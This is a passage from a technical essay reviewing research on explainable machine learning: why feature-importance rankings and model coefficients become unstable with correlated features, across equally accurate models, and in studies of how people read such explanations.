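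Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England published *Explainability in machine learning* in June 2026. They created two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. They repeated this 500 times and compared each ranking with the order of the true coefficients.

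The rank correlation was close to 1 with independent features, but with correlated features the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and the correlation was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three strongest features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

The linear regression helps to check what caused the loss. For a linear model, permutation importance is twice the feature's variance times its squared coefficient, regardless of correlation. Interventional Shapley values, LIME and partial dependence also depend on the fitted coefficients, which should be very accurate with 50,000 rows. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 and each feature a variance of 1, the typical error in a coefficient would be about 0.01 for independent features, and only 0.04 if the other features predicted 95% of each one's variation. So if the rankings for the linear regression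 also got much worse, correlation between pairs of features is not enough to explain the loss.

This result could have several other causes. If the correlated features had unequal variances, the order of the coefficients would be the wrong benchmark. A feature with a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a permutation importance of 2, while one with a coefficient of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2 has 5.12. The second feature affects predictions more, but a ranking by coefficient puts it lower. Fifty features with weak pairwise correlations can also together nearly determine one another, which would make the coefficients hard to estimate. Or the true coefficients may have been so close that tiny errors changed their order. If the test used conditional Shapley values, they would have differed from the coefficient order by design. Cickovic and Serafino don't state the coefficients,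 the scales of the features, the amount of noise or the version of SHAP, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

For the forest, the boosted trees and the neural network, a real loss is more plausible, because such models often rely on features correlated with the ones that matter. In that case, a score may have described the model correctly even though the model differed from the equation that generated the data. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with what drives the *outcome*, but they write as if the methods had hidden what drives the *model*. Their results are still a good reason not to treat a SHAP ranking as a list of what causes default. Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting scores for groups of related features and testing how a model responds to "what if" changes, much as Bilodeau and colleagues do.

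Yasenov and Adams-Cohen avoided the mismatch in their November 2026 simulations by deriving the correct Shapley values mathematically and comparing the estimates with them. Their Shapley tests had ten features, six of which were pure noise and did not count towards the ranking. Of the other four, two affected the outcome through their average, and a third affected it directly. The fourth was a *proxy* that had no effect of its own but could be correlated with the third.

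When the outcome was linear and the correlation within each pair was 0.9, the correct values were 0.475 for each of the first two features, 0.595 for the third and 0.405 for the proxy. A ranking that put the proxy close behind the real features would match these values but fail by the Bank staff's standard.

For outcomes with curved effects, the average rank correlation with the correct feature order was 0.80 and 0.81 for two tabular foundation models, and between 0.79 and 0.82 for three kinds of boosted trees. A linear model that couldn't fit the curves scored −0.04. When the outcome was linear, every model scored between 0.72 and 0.77. These figures understate the models' accuracy because the first two features are exactly tied. With only four features to rank, putting one of the tied pair slightly ahead limits the score to 0.95, even if everything else is right. On the other hand, the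 researchers gave the scoring method the true relationships among the features, which nobody has for real borrowers or patients.

The foundation models predicted the curved outcomes considerably better than the boosted trees. Over all the simulations, including larger ones with 50 features, their avoidable error was 12% to 13% of the outcome's variance, compared with 20% to 28% for the trees. Breiman expected a more accurate model to give more reliable information about nature, and the linear model's failure supports that. But among the models flexible enough to fit the curves, the more accurate ones were no better at ranking the features by their Shapley values.

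## Whether equally accurate models agree on which features matter

In the artificial example, where the outcome is X1 + X2 + 0.7 X3 plus noise and X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, an analyst could use either 1.9 X1 + 0.7 X3 or 1.9 X2 + 0.7 X3. The two models are equally accurate, but shuffling X1 shows that the first relies on it heavily and the second not at all. Each score is faithful to its model, but neither measures how much X1 matters in the data. Rudin and colleagues warn that researchers who each score a single model can draw conflicting conclusions from the same data.

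By examining all the good models instead of one, an analyst can also test Hoadley's claim that any important feature is replaceable.

### The lowest and highest importance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's *reliance* on a feature as

(error after shuffling the feature) / (error before shuffling).

A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the error. The analyst then finds the lowest and highest reliance among all models in the Rashomon set, a range that Fisher and colleagues call *model class reliance*. Subtracting the two errors instead of dividing them gives the permutation importance used so far, and the method works much the same way.

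For linear models in the artificial example, the range is easy to calculate. If X1's coefficient moves away from 1 by an amount d, the error increases least when X2's coefficient moves by 0.9d in the other direction, and the increase is then 0.19d². A margin of 0.04, or 1% of the best model's error, therefore allows X1's coefficient to be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.46. If the coefficients of X1 and X2 are b1 and b2, X1's permutation importance is 2 × b1 × (1.9 − 0.9 × b2).

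| Permutation importance | Best model | Range with a margin of 0.04 | Range with a margin of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (or X2) | 2.00 | 0.66 to 4.06 | 0 to 7.41 |
| X3 | 0.98 | 0.70 to 1.26 | 0.37 to 1.59 |
| X1 and X2 together | 7.60 | 6.82 to 8.38 | 5.90 to 9.30 |

If a feature's highest score is low, no good model relies on it much, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If its lowest score is high, every good model relies on it. If the range is wide, the data don't settle whether the feature matters.

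A feature whose lowest score is zero may still be needed when another feature is dropped. With the larger margin, some good models ignore X1 and others ignore X2, but none ignores both, because their joint score never falls below 5.90. An analyst who dropped every feature whose range reached zero would therefore drop both and be left with no good model. X1's removal importance is 0.19, so at that margin a model retrained without X1 is just accurate enough to count as good, and X1's range reaches zero.

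The range of importance scores depends on the accuracy margin and the class of models, but not on which training program the analyst uses. It can be hard to compute. For small trees, a program can list every good tree and score each one. For linear models and some flexible curves, Fisher and colleagues solve an optimisation problem that gives outer limits for the range. They leave neural networks as an open problem, because nobody can reliably find even the best network.

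Shuffling also creates impossible cases, and flexible models may disagree about these even when they agree about every real case. This disagreement can widen the range of reliance for reasons unrelated to real people. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of reliance.

Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, whose formula is secret, by fitting flexible models to the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County. They then found the range of how much the good imitations could rely on race and sex. That range includes the true figure for COMPAS if at least one good imitation relies on them as much as COMPAS does, but nobody can check this without the formula. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race, sex and unrecorded stand-ins for them were probably not the main influences on the score, though the result does not rule out a smaller influence. This is more cautious than ProPublica's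 conclusion, which came from a single linear imitation.

### Allowing for a different sample

The range of a feature's importance across good models can change a great deal with the sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 *bootstrap* samples from an artificial dataset of 124 cases, each by picking 124 cases at random and allowing repeats. The number of good trees per sample varied from ten to over ten thousand. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, so some good trees did not rely on it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where every good tree seemed to rely on it.

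Their remedy combines the samples. For each sample, the program lists the good trees, scores the feature in every tree, and records the share of trees at or below each score. It then averages these shares over the samples. Each sample counts equally, so if 8 of 10 good trees don't use a feature in one sample and 2,000 of 10,000 don't use it in another, the average is 50%. The result is a distribution of importance instead of two end points.

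On four artificial problems, this method and four older ones all separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones perfectly. But this method's ranges contained the true importance in about 95% of new datasets, while the ranges from each older method missed the true importance of at least one feature almost every time.

Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes associated with high levels of HIV in 14,614 infected cells. The top gene was LINC00486, which nobody had linked to HIV before. On average, its score was above zero in 78.4% of the good trees. The range of scores included zero in 96.2% of the samples, so an analyst using only the range from one sample would usually not have learned whether the gene mattered.

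The 78.4% is a share of trees, so a feature that fits into many slightly different trees gets more weight. The figure is not the probability that the gene affects HIV. The cells also came from only two donors, so resampling them cannot show how much the result would vary among patients.

The method's guarantee assumes that models whose errors are close to the true model's also assign similar importance. This assumption is least helpful when features are highly correlated. In the artificial example, a margin of 0.04 lets X1's coefficient range from 0.54 to 1.46. If X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.99, the same margin would let the coefficient range from −0.42 to 2.42.

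### Keeping only the comparisons that hold

In *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), Gabriel Laberge and colleagues keep a comparison between two features only if all the good models agree on it. This can preserve information that is lost when each feature's range of scores is considered separately. With a margin of 0.015 in the artificial example, X1 scores between 1.09 and 3.18 and X3 between 0.81 and 1.15. The ranges overlap, but X3 does not score above X1 in any good model, because lowering X1's score as far as possible leaves no margin for raising X3's.

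The good models also all rank X2 above X3, but they differ on the order of X1 and X2. This gives a *partial order*, in which X1 and X2 are both above X3 but are not ranked against each other. With a margin of 0.04, some good models score X3 above X1 and others score it above X2, so no pair of features can be ranked.

### Features that nobody recorded

The FICO loan data don't include income, and a feature that matters in every good model of those data might not matter if income were included. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) extends the range of a feature's importance to allow for missing variables like this.

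Imagine dividing the applicants by income and finding the best model of the recorded features for each income group. If each of these models would have an error of at most ε on *all* the applicants, then they all belong to the set of models with errors up to ε. The analyst can search that set without knowing anyone's income. The feature's importance in the complete model then lies between

(lowest importance in the set) − τ − α and (highest importance in the set) + τ + α.

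Here α allows for sampling error, and τ allows for a feature mattering more to a model in one income group than in others. The analyst has to choose ε and τ because they cannot be determined from the recorded data. In tests on partly artificial data, the ranges contained the true importance more than 80% of the time, which was the target, but the researchers had supplied the correct ε and τ.

On the FICO data, the best small tree misclassifies 29% of applicants. Every nearly optimal tree relies on the external risk estimate, the credit bureau score that supplies six of the ten points on the five-line scorecard. This counts against Hoadley's claim, at least for small trees using the recorded features. But if the analyst sets ε at 32%, the set includes a tree that doesn't rely on the estimate.

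Donnelly and colleagues go too far in concluding that other features could "easily" replace the estimate. The calculation shows that unrecorded features might make the estimate unnecessary if they carry enough information, but not that such features exist.

### One tree against ten thousand

How much the choice of model matters on real data has to be measured. With only ten features and trees of depth four, the Rashomon set can contain more than a trillion trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lists trees from best to worst, so the analyst can stop after any number of them. The analyst then doesn't have to guess a suitable margin for how much worse than the best tree the others may be. The right margin is hard to guess because it varies by dataset. A margin of 16% gave about ten trees on one medical dataset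 and more than a million on another.

Arslan and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much worse the best trees became. They did this once using only the single best tree and again using the best 10,000, then compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which is

(share of feature pairs in the same order) − (share in the opposite order).

Across 29 datasets, tau ranged from 0.79, where about 90% of the pairs agreed, to −0.22 on a bank's marketing data, where most pairs disagreed. It reached 0.7 on only five datasets, and on the FICO data it was 0.13, little better than chance.

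These figures probably overstate the disagreement about important features. The FICO data in this test had 17 yes-or-no features. If the best tree uses only six of them, removing any of the other 11 leaves the tree unchanged, so all 11 score zero and their order is arbitrary. Agreement on the top five features was good on 19 of the 29 datasets, though not on the FICO data. Using 100 trees instead of one raised tau to 0.79 on the FICO data and to at least 0.7 on 17 datasets in all.

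### A theorem with a four-line proof

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) features can have all of these properties:

- *Faithful*: if a model scores one feature above another, the ranking does too.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

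The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another model scores the second higher. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. But one of the models scores the two features in the opposite order, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

Nearly all of this follows from the definitions, because a stable ranking is a single list, and a single list cannot match two models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and acknowledge that it is deliberately simple. Correlation enters the proof only through the assumption that the models disagree, and the proof does not show how often they do. A ranking that changed once in a million retrainings would still count as unstable.

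The assumption is easy to justify for interchangeable features such as X1 and X2. The models 1.2 X1 + 0.8 X2 + 0.7 X3 and 0.8 X1 + 1.2 X2 + 0.7 X3 are equally accurate and rank the two features in opposite orders. This would be true even if X1 and X2 were independent, but correlation brings both models closer to the minimum error. Each model's error is 0.008 above the minimum when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.08 above it when the correlation is zero, so chance in training is more likely to produce such models when features are correlated.

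Caraker and colleagues also prove that if two features are interchangeable and the training program favours neither, any fixed order of the two is wrong for half of the models. Correlated features can still keep the same order every time if their importance clearly differs. In a set of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order stayed stable because age contributed about three times as much.

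### How often retraining changes the order

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed used in training. They compared the average absolute SHAP scores of each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the rest about which feature scored higher. 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

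The paper's introduction describes this as the "most important feature" changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey did not measure whether the top feature changed. A dataset could count as unstable even if only two features near the bottom of the ranking changed order. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could change order.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate of the share of unstable datasets, because testing 20 models will miss many pairs that are just above the threshold. But the test also raises false alarms. A pair whose order truly changes 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. With 30 such independent pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 90%. The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

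Their closer study of breast tumours is more convincing. The largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order changed in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 changed order only 2% of the time. Some of the instability arose because each model had a different split of training and test cases. When the researchers kept the split fixed, the number of unstable feature pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

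Disagreement between models about which features matter could affect the reasons lenders give for refusing loans. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonuses, and trained 25 models. The main reason for refusal depended on the model for 43% of the refused applicants. They designed the income features to overlap, so the study shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it happens with real lenders.

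### How unequally boosted trees share credit

Caraker and colleagues also derived a formula for how unequally boosted trees treat two correlated features. Once the first tree has used one feature, only 1 − ρ² of the other's variance is new information, where ρ is their correlation. If later trees choose between the features in proportion to what each can offer, the first feature ends up with

1 / (1 − ρ²)

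times as much importance as the second. At a correlation of 0.9 this is 5.3, so out of 100 trees about 84 would use the first feature and 16 the second.

In experiments, the ratio at that correlation was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. One reason is that a single split captures only part of a feature's variance, 2/π or about 64% when a bell-shaped feature is split at its middle. Replacing ρ² with 0.64ρ² lowers the predicted ratio to 2.1, close to the 2.0 measured for trees with one split.

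The correction works less well for deeper trees. With trees of depth six, the ratio was already 1.65 at a correlation of 0.3 and rose only to 1.90 at 0.9, so most of the inequality had little to do with correlation. Each tree in these experiments also made its full correction. Explainable boosting machines take much smaller steps, which should spread credit more evenly, as they did between X1 and X2.

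### Averaging the scores of many models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models with different seeds and averaging their SHAP scores. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, this reduced the rate of order changes within a correlated group from 18.7% to 3.7%.

Features that are truly tied will still have slightly different average importance scores by chance, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues report a tie if the average gap between two features is less than 1.96 times its sampling error. With few models, this rule can also declare a tie between features that really differ.

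The number of models needed for a 5% chance of the wrong order is about

2.71 × (standard deviation of the gap / average gap)².

For tumour perimeter and area, this comes to about 120. With 25 models, the order of these two features still changed 29.8% of the time. It never changed with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models in total, so each average of 50 probably used the same models.

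Changing the seed also yields only the models that one training program tends to produce. If the program consistently selects one of two correlated features, all 25 models may agree, even though an equally accurate model of another kind would rely on the other feature. The ranges that Fisher and colleagues calculate account for such models if they belong to the chosen class.

The average also describes 25 models, when only one of them refused the applicant. A lender could avoid this by basing its decisions on the average of the 25 predictions. Because Shapley values are additive, the applicant's scores for the averaged prediction are exactly the averages of the separate models' scores, provided that the lender uses the same comparison group throughout. The explanation would then be faithful to the model that refused the loan. Retraining could still swap the order of two tied features, but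 the difference between their scores would usually be smaller.

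## Whether a sparse model's own coefficients can be trusted

A sparse model needs no separate importance scores, because anyone can read its coefficients and see exactly what it computes. The coefficients are less reliable as facts about borrowers or patients, though people often treat them that way. Training had to choose among overlapping features, and the finished model doesn't show which ones were left out or how close they came to being included.

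### Keeping one of two correlated features

Suppose an analyst wants a model with only two features for the artificial example, in which X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9.

| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| X1 + X2 + 0.7 X3 | 52% |
| 1.9 X1 + 0.7 X3 | 49% |
| 1.9 X2 + 0.7 X3 | 49% |
| X1 + X2 | 46% |

In the second model, X2 looks irrelevant and X1 looks nearly twice as strong as it is. In the third model, the two variables swap roles. Nothing in the population favours either model, so which one is chosen depends on chance differences in the sample.

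The lasso, a common way to fit sparse linear models, shows how small those differences can be. It minimises

(half the mean squared error) + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients).

As λ falls from a high value, features enter the model one at a time. Each enters when its covariance with the part of the outcome the model doesn't yet predict reaches λ. In the population, X1 and X2 both have a covariance of 1.9 with the outcome. In a sample of 100 cases, the two covariances will typically differ by about 0.1 by chance.

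Suppose they are 1.95 for X1 and 1.85 for X2. X1 enters first and begins to predict most of what X2 could have predicted. X2 then stays out until λ has fallen by

(gap between the covariances) / (1 − correlation) = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1,

which means until λ reaches 0.95. At every setting between 1.95 and 0.95, the lasso drops X2 because of a difference that another sample could easily reverse. If the features were independent, X2 would enter almost immediately, at 1.85.

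With λ at 0.19, the lasso in this example keeps both correlated features, with coefficients of 1.4 and 0.4. Caraker and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that the lasso gives one of two correlated features infinitely more importance than the other at any positive correlation.

An exact search for the best two-feature model would have the same problem, because it would normally pick whichever of X1 and X2 did slightly better in the sample. Liu and Lodi used their solver to list many near-best models instead of one. They generated 1,000 cases with 1,000 features, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9 and ten widely spaced features affected a yes-or-no outcome. They collected the best 1,000 logistic models with at most ten features. The features these models used most matched the true ones closely, except that feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600. The two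 had similar importance scores, so Liu and Lodi consider them nearly interchangeable. An analyst could therefore prove that a model fits the training data better than any other of its size and still name the wrong feature.

### A large weight on an unrelated feature

A coefficient can mislead even when the model is perfect. Suppose a wholesaler wants to know the weight of fruit in a crate, Z, and records two things: the weight of the full crate, Z + D, and the weight of the crate when empty, D. The perfect model is

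(Z + D) − D = Z,

with coefficients of 1 and −1. If heavy crates hold no more fruit than light ones, the weight of the empty crate is unrelated to the outcome, yet its coefficient is as large as the other one. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*, because the model uses it to cancel unwanted variation in another feature. Hospital records would contain one if dehydration raised the concentration of a blood marker and a second test measured only dehydration.

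*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings, where one channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. In a second example, two mental states differ in their average reading on channel 1 but not on channel 2. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the mental state. The best linear model of both channels reaches 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The noise in the two channels is strongly correlated, so channel 2 helps the model remove the noise from channel 1.

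Some post-hoc scores have the same problem. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), several methods designed for neural networks return the coefficients when the model is linear.

Whether the suppressor's coefficient is a mistake depends on what "important" means. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) defines an important feature as one with a statistical association with the outcome, which rules out the weight of the empty crate. But if Z and D vary equally, a model that includes the crate's weight explains all the variance in the fruit's weight, while a sparser model that drops it explains only half.

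For readers who want to know about the data, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each coefficient with an *activation pattern*:

(covariance of the feature with the prediction) / (variance of the prediction).

The full crate scores 1 and the empty crate scores 0. The same formula partly undoes the arbitrary choice between X1 and X2.

| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients, full model | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
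| Coefficients, model without X2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Activation pattern, full model | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Activation pattern, model without X2 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The two patterns are nearly the same, although the coefficients are very different. But a feature that is only correlated with the real cause also scores high in a pattern. If the outcome depended on X1 alone, X2 would still score 0.9, compared with 1 for X1. A pattern measures association with the prediction, so it can't show which features the model uses or which ones have effects of their own.

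*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) points out that additive models can also give weight to suppressors. Its method, PatternGAM, extends activation patterns to curves. These constructed examples show that the problem can occur, but not how often it seriously misleads people who read models of loans or illness.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

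Generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per feature, give the training procedure more freedom than linear models do. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared nine ways of fitting them on ten datasets. Four leading methods had average AUCs within 0.002 of each other, but the curves they fitted could be very different.

On the Florida records of rearrest, one model (AUC 0.745) showed almost no effect of race, while a spline model (AUC 0.743) showed a strong one. Risk also rose steeply with a defendant's length of stay in jail in the spline model, but a third model (AUC 0.742) showed no effect of jail stay. A reader who saw only one of these models could draw a confident conclusion about race or jail stay that another model would contradict.

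The model with almost no race effect was a sparse variant of the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It was trained by always choosing the feature that reduced the error most, instead of taking the features in turn. Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse model can absorb a racial pattern into correlated features, such as postcode, which hides it from anyone checking the curve for race.

They also argue that sparse models predict less well for small groups, but their evidence is mixed. On census data used to predict income, the sparse variant's loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 19% higher for 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". But removing race from the ordinary EBM raised that group's loss by only 1%, so ignoring race explains little of the difference. The evidence is stronger for 311 Native Americans. The sparse variant's loss was 7% higher for them, and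 removing race from the ordinary EBM raised their loss by nearly 6%. Some groups in the Florida data were too small to show much, including one of 31 people and another of 11.

Chang, Caruana and colleagues prefer tree-based models because their curves can reveal sudden jumps. In records of intensive-care patients, the EBM's risk curve for a measure of blood oxygen dropped sharply at 332. This happened because doctors often don't take the measurement in healthier patients, and the missing values had been filled in with the average, 332. The spline model smoothed over the drop and underestimated the risk for other patients with nearby values.

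The EBM's curve for blood pressure also dipped near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models' curves still dropped at 175 and jumped at 225. A sudden change in an EBM curve is therefore a reason to check the records, but it does not by itself establish that doctors changed treatment at that value.

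### Curves that can imitate each other

Different curves can fit equally well because of *concurvity*, which occurs when a curve in one feature can closely imitate a combination of curves in others. If h(x1) is nearly equal to g(x2) for every real case, then

f1(x1) + f2(x2) ≈ [f1(x1) + Δ × h(x1)] + [f2(x2) − Δ × g(x2)]

for any number Δ. The analyst can make both curves as steep as they like without noticeably changing the predictions. Correlation is the special case in which h and g are straight lines.

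*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) gives an example in which one feature can replace another. The outcome depends on the cube of a feature X5, which is almost exactly the square of another feature, X3. A curve that follows the sixth power of X3 is therefore almost the same as the cube of X5. A model with the right features had a typical error of 0.528, and one with X3 instead of X5 had 0.539. Both models' curves were easy to draw, but only the first model used X5, the feature that directly affected the outcome.

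Concurvity can also produce large effects that cancel out. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) trained additive models made of small neural networks to predict California house prices. The curves for an area's population and its number of households largely cancelled each other, so either curve alone would have exaggerated its feature's effect. Adding a penalty on the average correlation between the features' contributions flattened both curves and made importance scores vary less across 60 training runs. The curve for income, which was mostly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed.

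The penalty raised the typical test error by 10%, from about 0.58 to 0.64. That is larger than the average gap of about 4% between the EBM and LightGBM on TabArena, though Siems and colleagues describe accuracy as still high.

A steadier model does not always contain the right features. When one feature determined the outcome and a second had a correlation of 0.9 with the first, the penalised models tended to select the right one, but their choice was arbitrary when the two features were identical. Zhang and colleagues also note that the penalty measures only linear correlation, so curves can have a low penalty and still depend on each other. They recommend showing experts several good models, which would at least make clear that more than one explanation fits the data.

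### Whether people can read the curves

All these objections depend on a reader being able to make sense of a curve. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and two-feature maps of EBMs are often too irregular to compare with what experts know. In an EBM that predicts who survived the *Titanic*, for example, the curves for age and fare go up and down without a clear trend.

Koike's alternative is a sum of smooth terms, each shaped like a hill or a valley and depending on at most two features. One version for the *Titanic* has only three terms. One raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, and another lowers it for older passengers in third class.

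With 15 such shapes, the model's AUC on the *Titanic* data was 0.869, against 0.865 for an EBM with pair terms, a negligible difference on 712 passengers. But on hourly bicycle rentals, its typical error was 66, compared with 49 for an EBM with pair terms and 100 for one without. Simpler shapes can therefore make a model considerably less accurate, and 15 maps are still a lot to study. Koike judged readability by looking at the plots and did not test whether people understood one kind better than the other.

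A smooth, hill-shaped curve also could not have shown the sharp drop at 332 in the hospital data. Some irregularities like this are noise and others are faults in the records, and a model that can't fit them will hide both kinds.

### When the exact model is what matters

People who want to contest or correct a decision can answer many of these criticisms, because they need to know how this model reached its result, even if a different model would have been just as accurate. Haufe and colleagues similarly distinguish between a surgeon, who has to know which parts of the brain produce a signal before deciding where to cut, and a device that helps a paralysed patient communicate, which only has to decode the signal accurately. Zhang and colleagues accept that one predictable model may be enough for automating decisions, though not for understanding the data.

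Suppose a lender uses 1.9 X1 + 0.7 X3 as a risk score. If a clerk recorded an applicant's X1 one unit too high, correcting it lowers the score by 1.9. Correcting an error in X2 doesn't change the score. The applicant can work this out without knowing about the mirror-image model.

Repairing a model is harder if its features overlap. Doctors who find a dangerous term for asthma can delete it, as Caruana and colleagues proposed. But if two large curves cancel each other, deleting one leaves nothing to offset the other and may make the predictions much worse. Whoever edits the model has to examine overlapping features together and test the result.

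The coefficients are also a poor guide to what would happen if an applicant changed. Lowering X1 by one unit cuts the score by 1.9, but if the original equation describes causes, it cuts the outcome by only 1. The other 0.9 reflects the effect of X2, which the applicant has not changed. And if the lender later rebuilds its model using X2 instead of X1, lowering X1 will no longer improve the score.

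The choice between the two models also matters to people whose records are correct. If one lender used X1, another used X2, and each refused the half of applicants with the highest scores, they would disagree about 13% of applicants. An applicant refused by only the first lender could see that X1 was responsible, and could fairly ask why the lender had chosen it when X2 predicted just as well. The lender could avoid that arbitrary choice by using both features, which would add one coefficient to the model.

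## What people do with readable models and importance scores

Experiments show that people often misinterpret readable models and importance scores or fail to act sensibly on them, even when they work with data for a living.

### Pricing flats with and without the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Each participant had a model with either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every flat, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

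In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each flat, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they followed its predictions no more closely than participants with an eight-feature black box followed theirs. On average, participants' estimates would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

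The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they badly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see that coefficient corrected the mistake less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high.

In the third experiment, participants priced every flat before they saw a model, and the disadvantage of showing coefficients disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but a warning about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms largely removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients had distracted people from the flat itself. Both remedies are easy to apply, so the result is a better argument against showing coefficients by default than against using readable models. The researchers had used the coefficients to work out which flats the model would overprice, which they note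 would have been harder with a black box.

In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight coefficients did worst. The coefficient for the number of rooms was negative, so extra rooms seemed to make a flat cheaper. It was negative because the number of rooms is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but the researchers suspect that some participants took it for an error.

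### Data scientists and planted errors

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned over $50,000. Six had a GAM with its curves, and five had boosted trees with SHAP scores. The researchers had planted errors in the data, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense.

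The data also recorded education twice, once as a category and once as a number. The two columns split education's importance between them, so each seemed less important than education as a whole. Only three of the 11 participants noticed this, though it is about the simplest problem that correlation can cause. The participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

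In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, those given GAM charts read them more accurately and with less effort than those given SHAP charts. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as the others. Nori and Caruana, who helped develop the GAM software, were among the researchers, so the comparison between GAMs and SHAP needs some caution. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports a separate test in which online workers looked for the same kind of error in missing values. Workers with either GAM or SHAP charts did better than those with LIME or the prediction alone.

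Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, questioned 168 people working in education and 168 in property. Each person used one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, with or without SHAP scores. They had to predict each model's output for a student or a house, and name the feature that most affected the model's output. Their performance did not differ significantly between readable models and black boxes on either task, and they found the readable models more confusing.

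This does not show that the two kinds are equally easy to understand. Each study had only 160 answers for each kind of model, so it could have missed a real difference of up to about ten percentage points. All participants also saw a ranking of the model's features, which gave black-box users much of what they needed. Still, the study found that people using decision trees often named the feature at the top of the tree as the most important, whether or not it was.

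### Fraud analysts and doctors

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real online orders, about 15% of them fraudulent, and could approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They saw 500 orders in each of seven conditions, five of which are in the table. Lost revenue is a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned, with a missed fraud weighted nearly four times as heavily as a wrongly blocked order of the same value.

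| What the analysts saw | Seconds per order | Frauds caught | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79 | 49% | 9.5% |
| Details and risk score | 51 | 49% | 8.9% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 67 | 38% | 9.7% |
| Details, score and LIME | 58 | 39% | 11.6% |
| Details, score and randomly chosen features | 56 | 39% | 9.0% |

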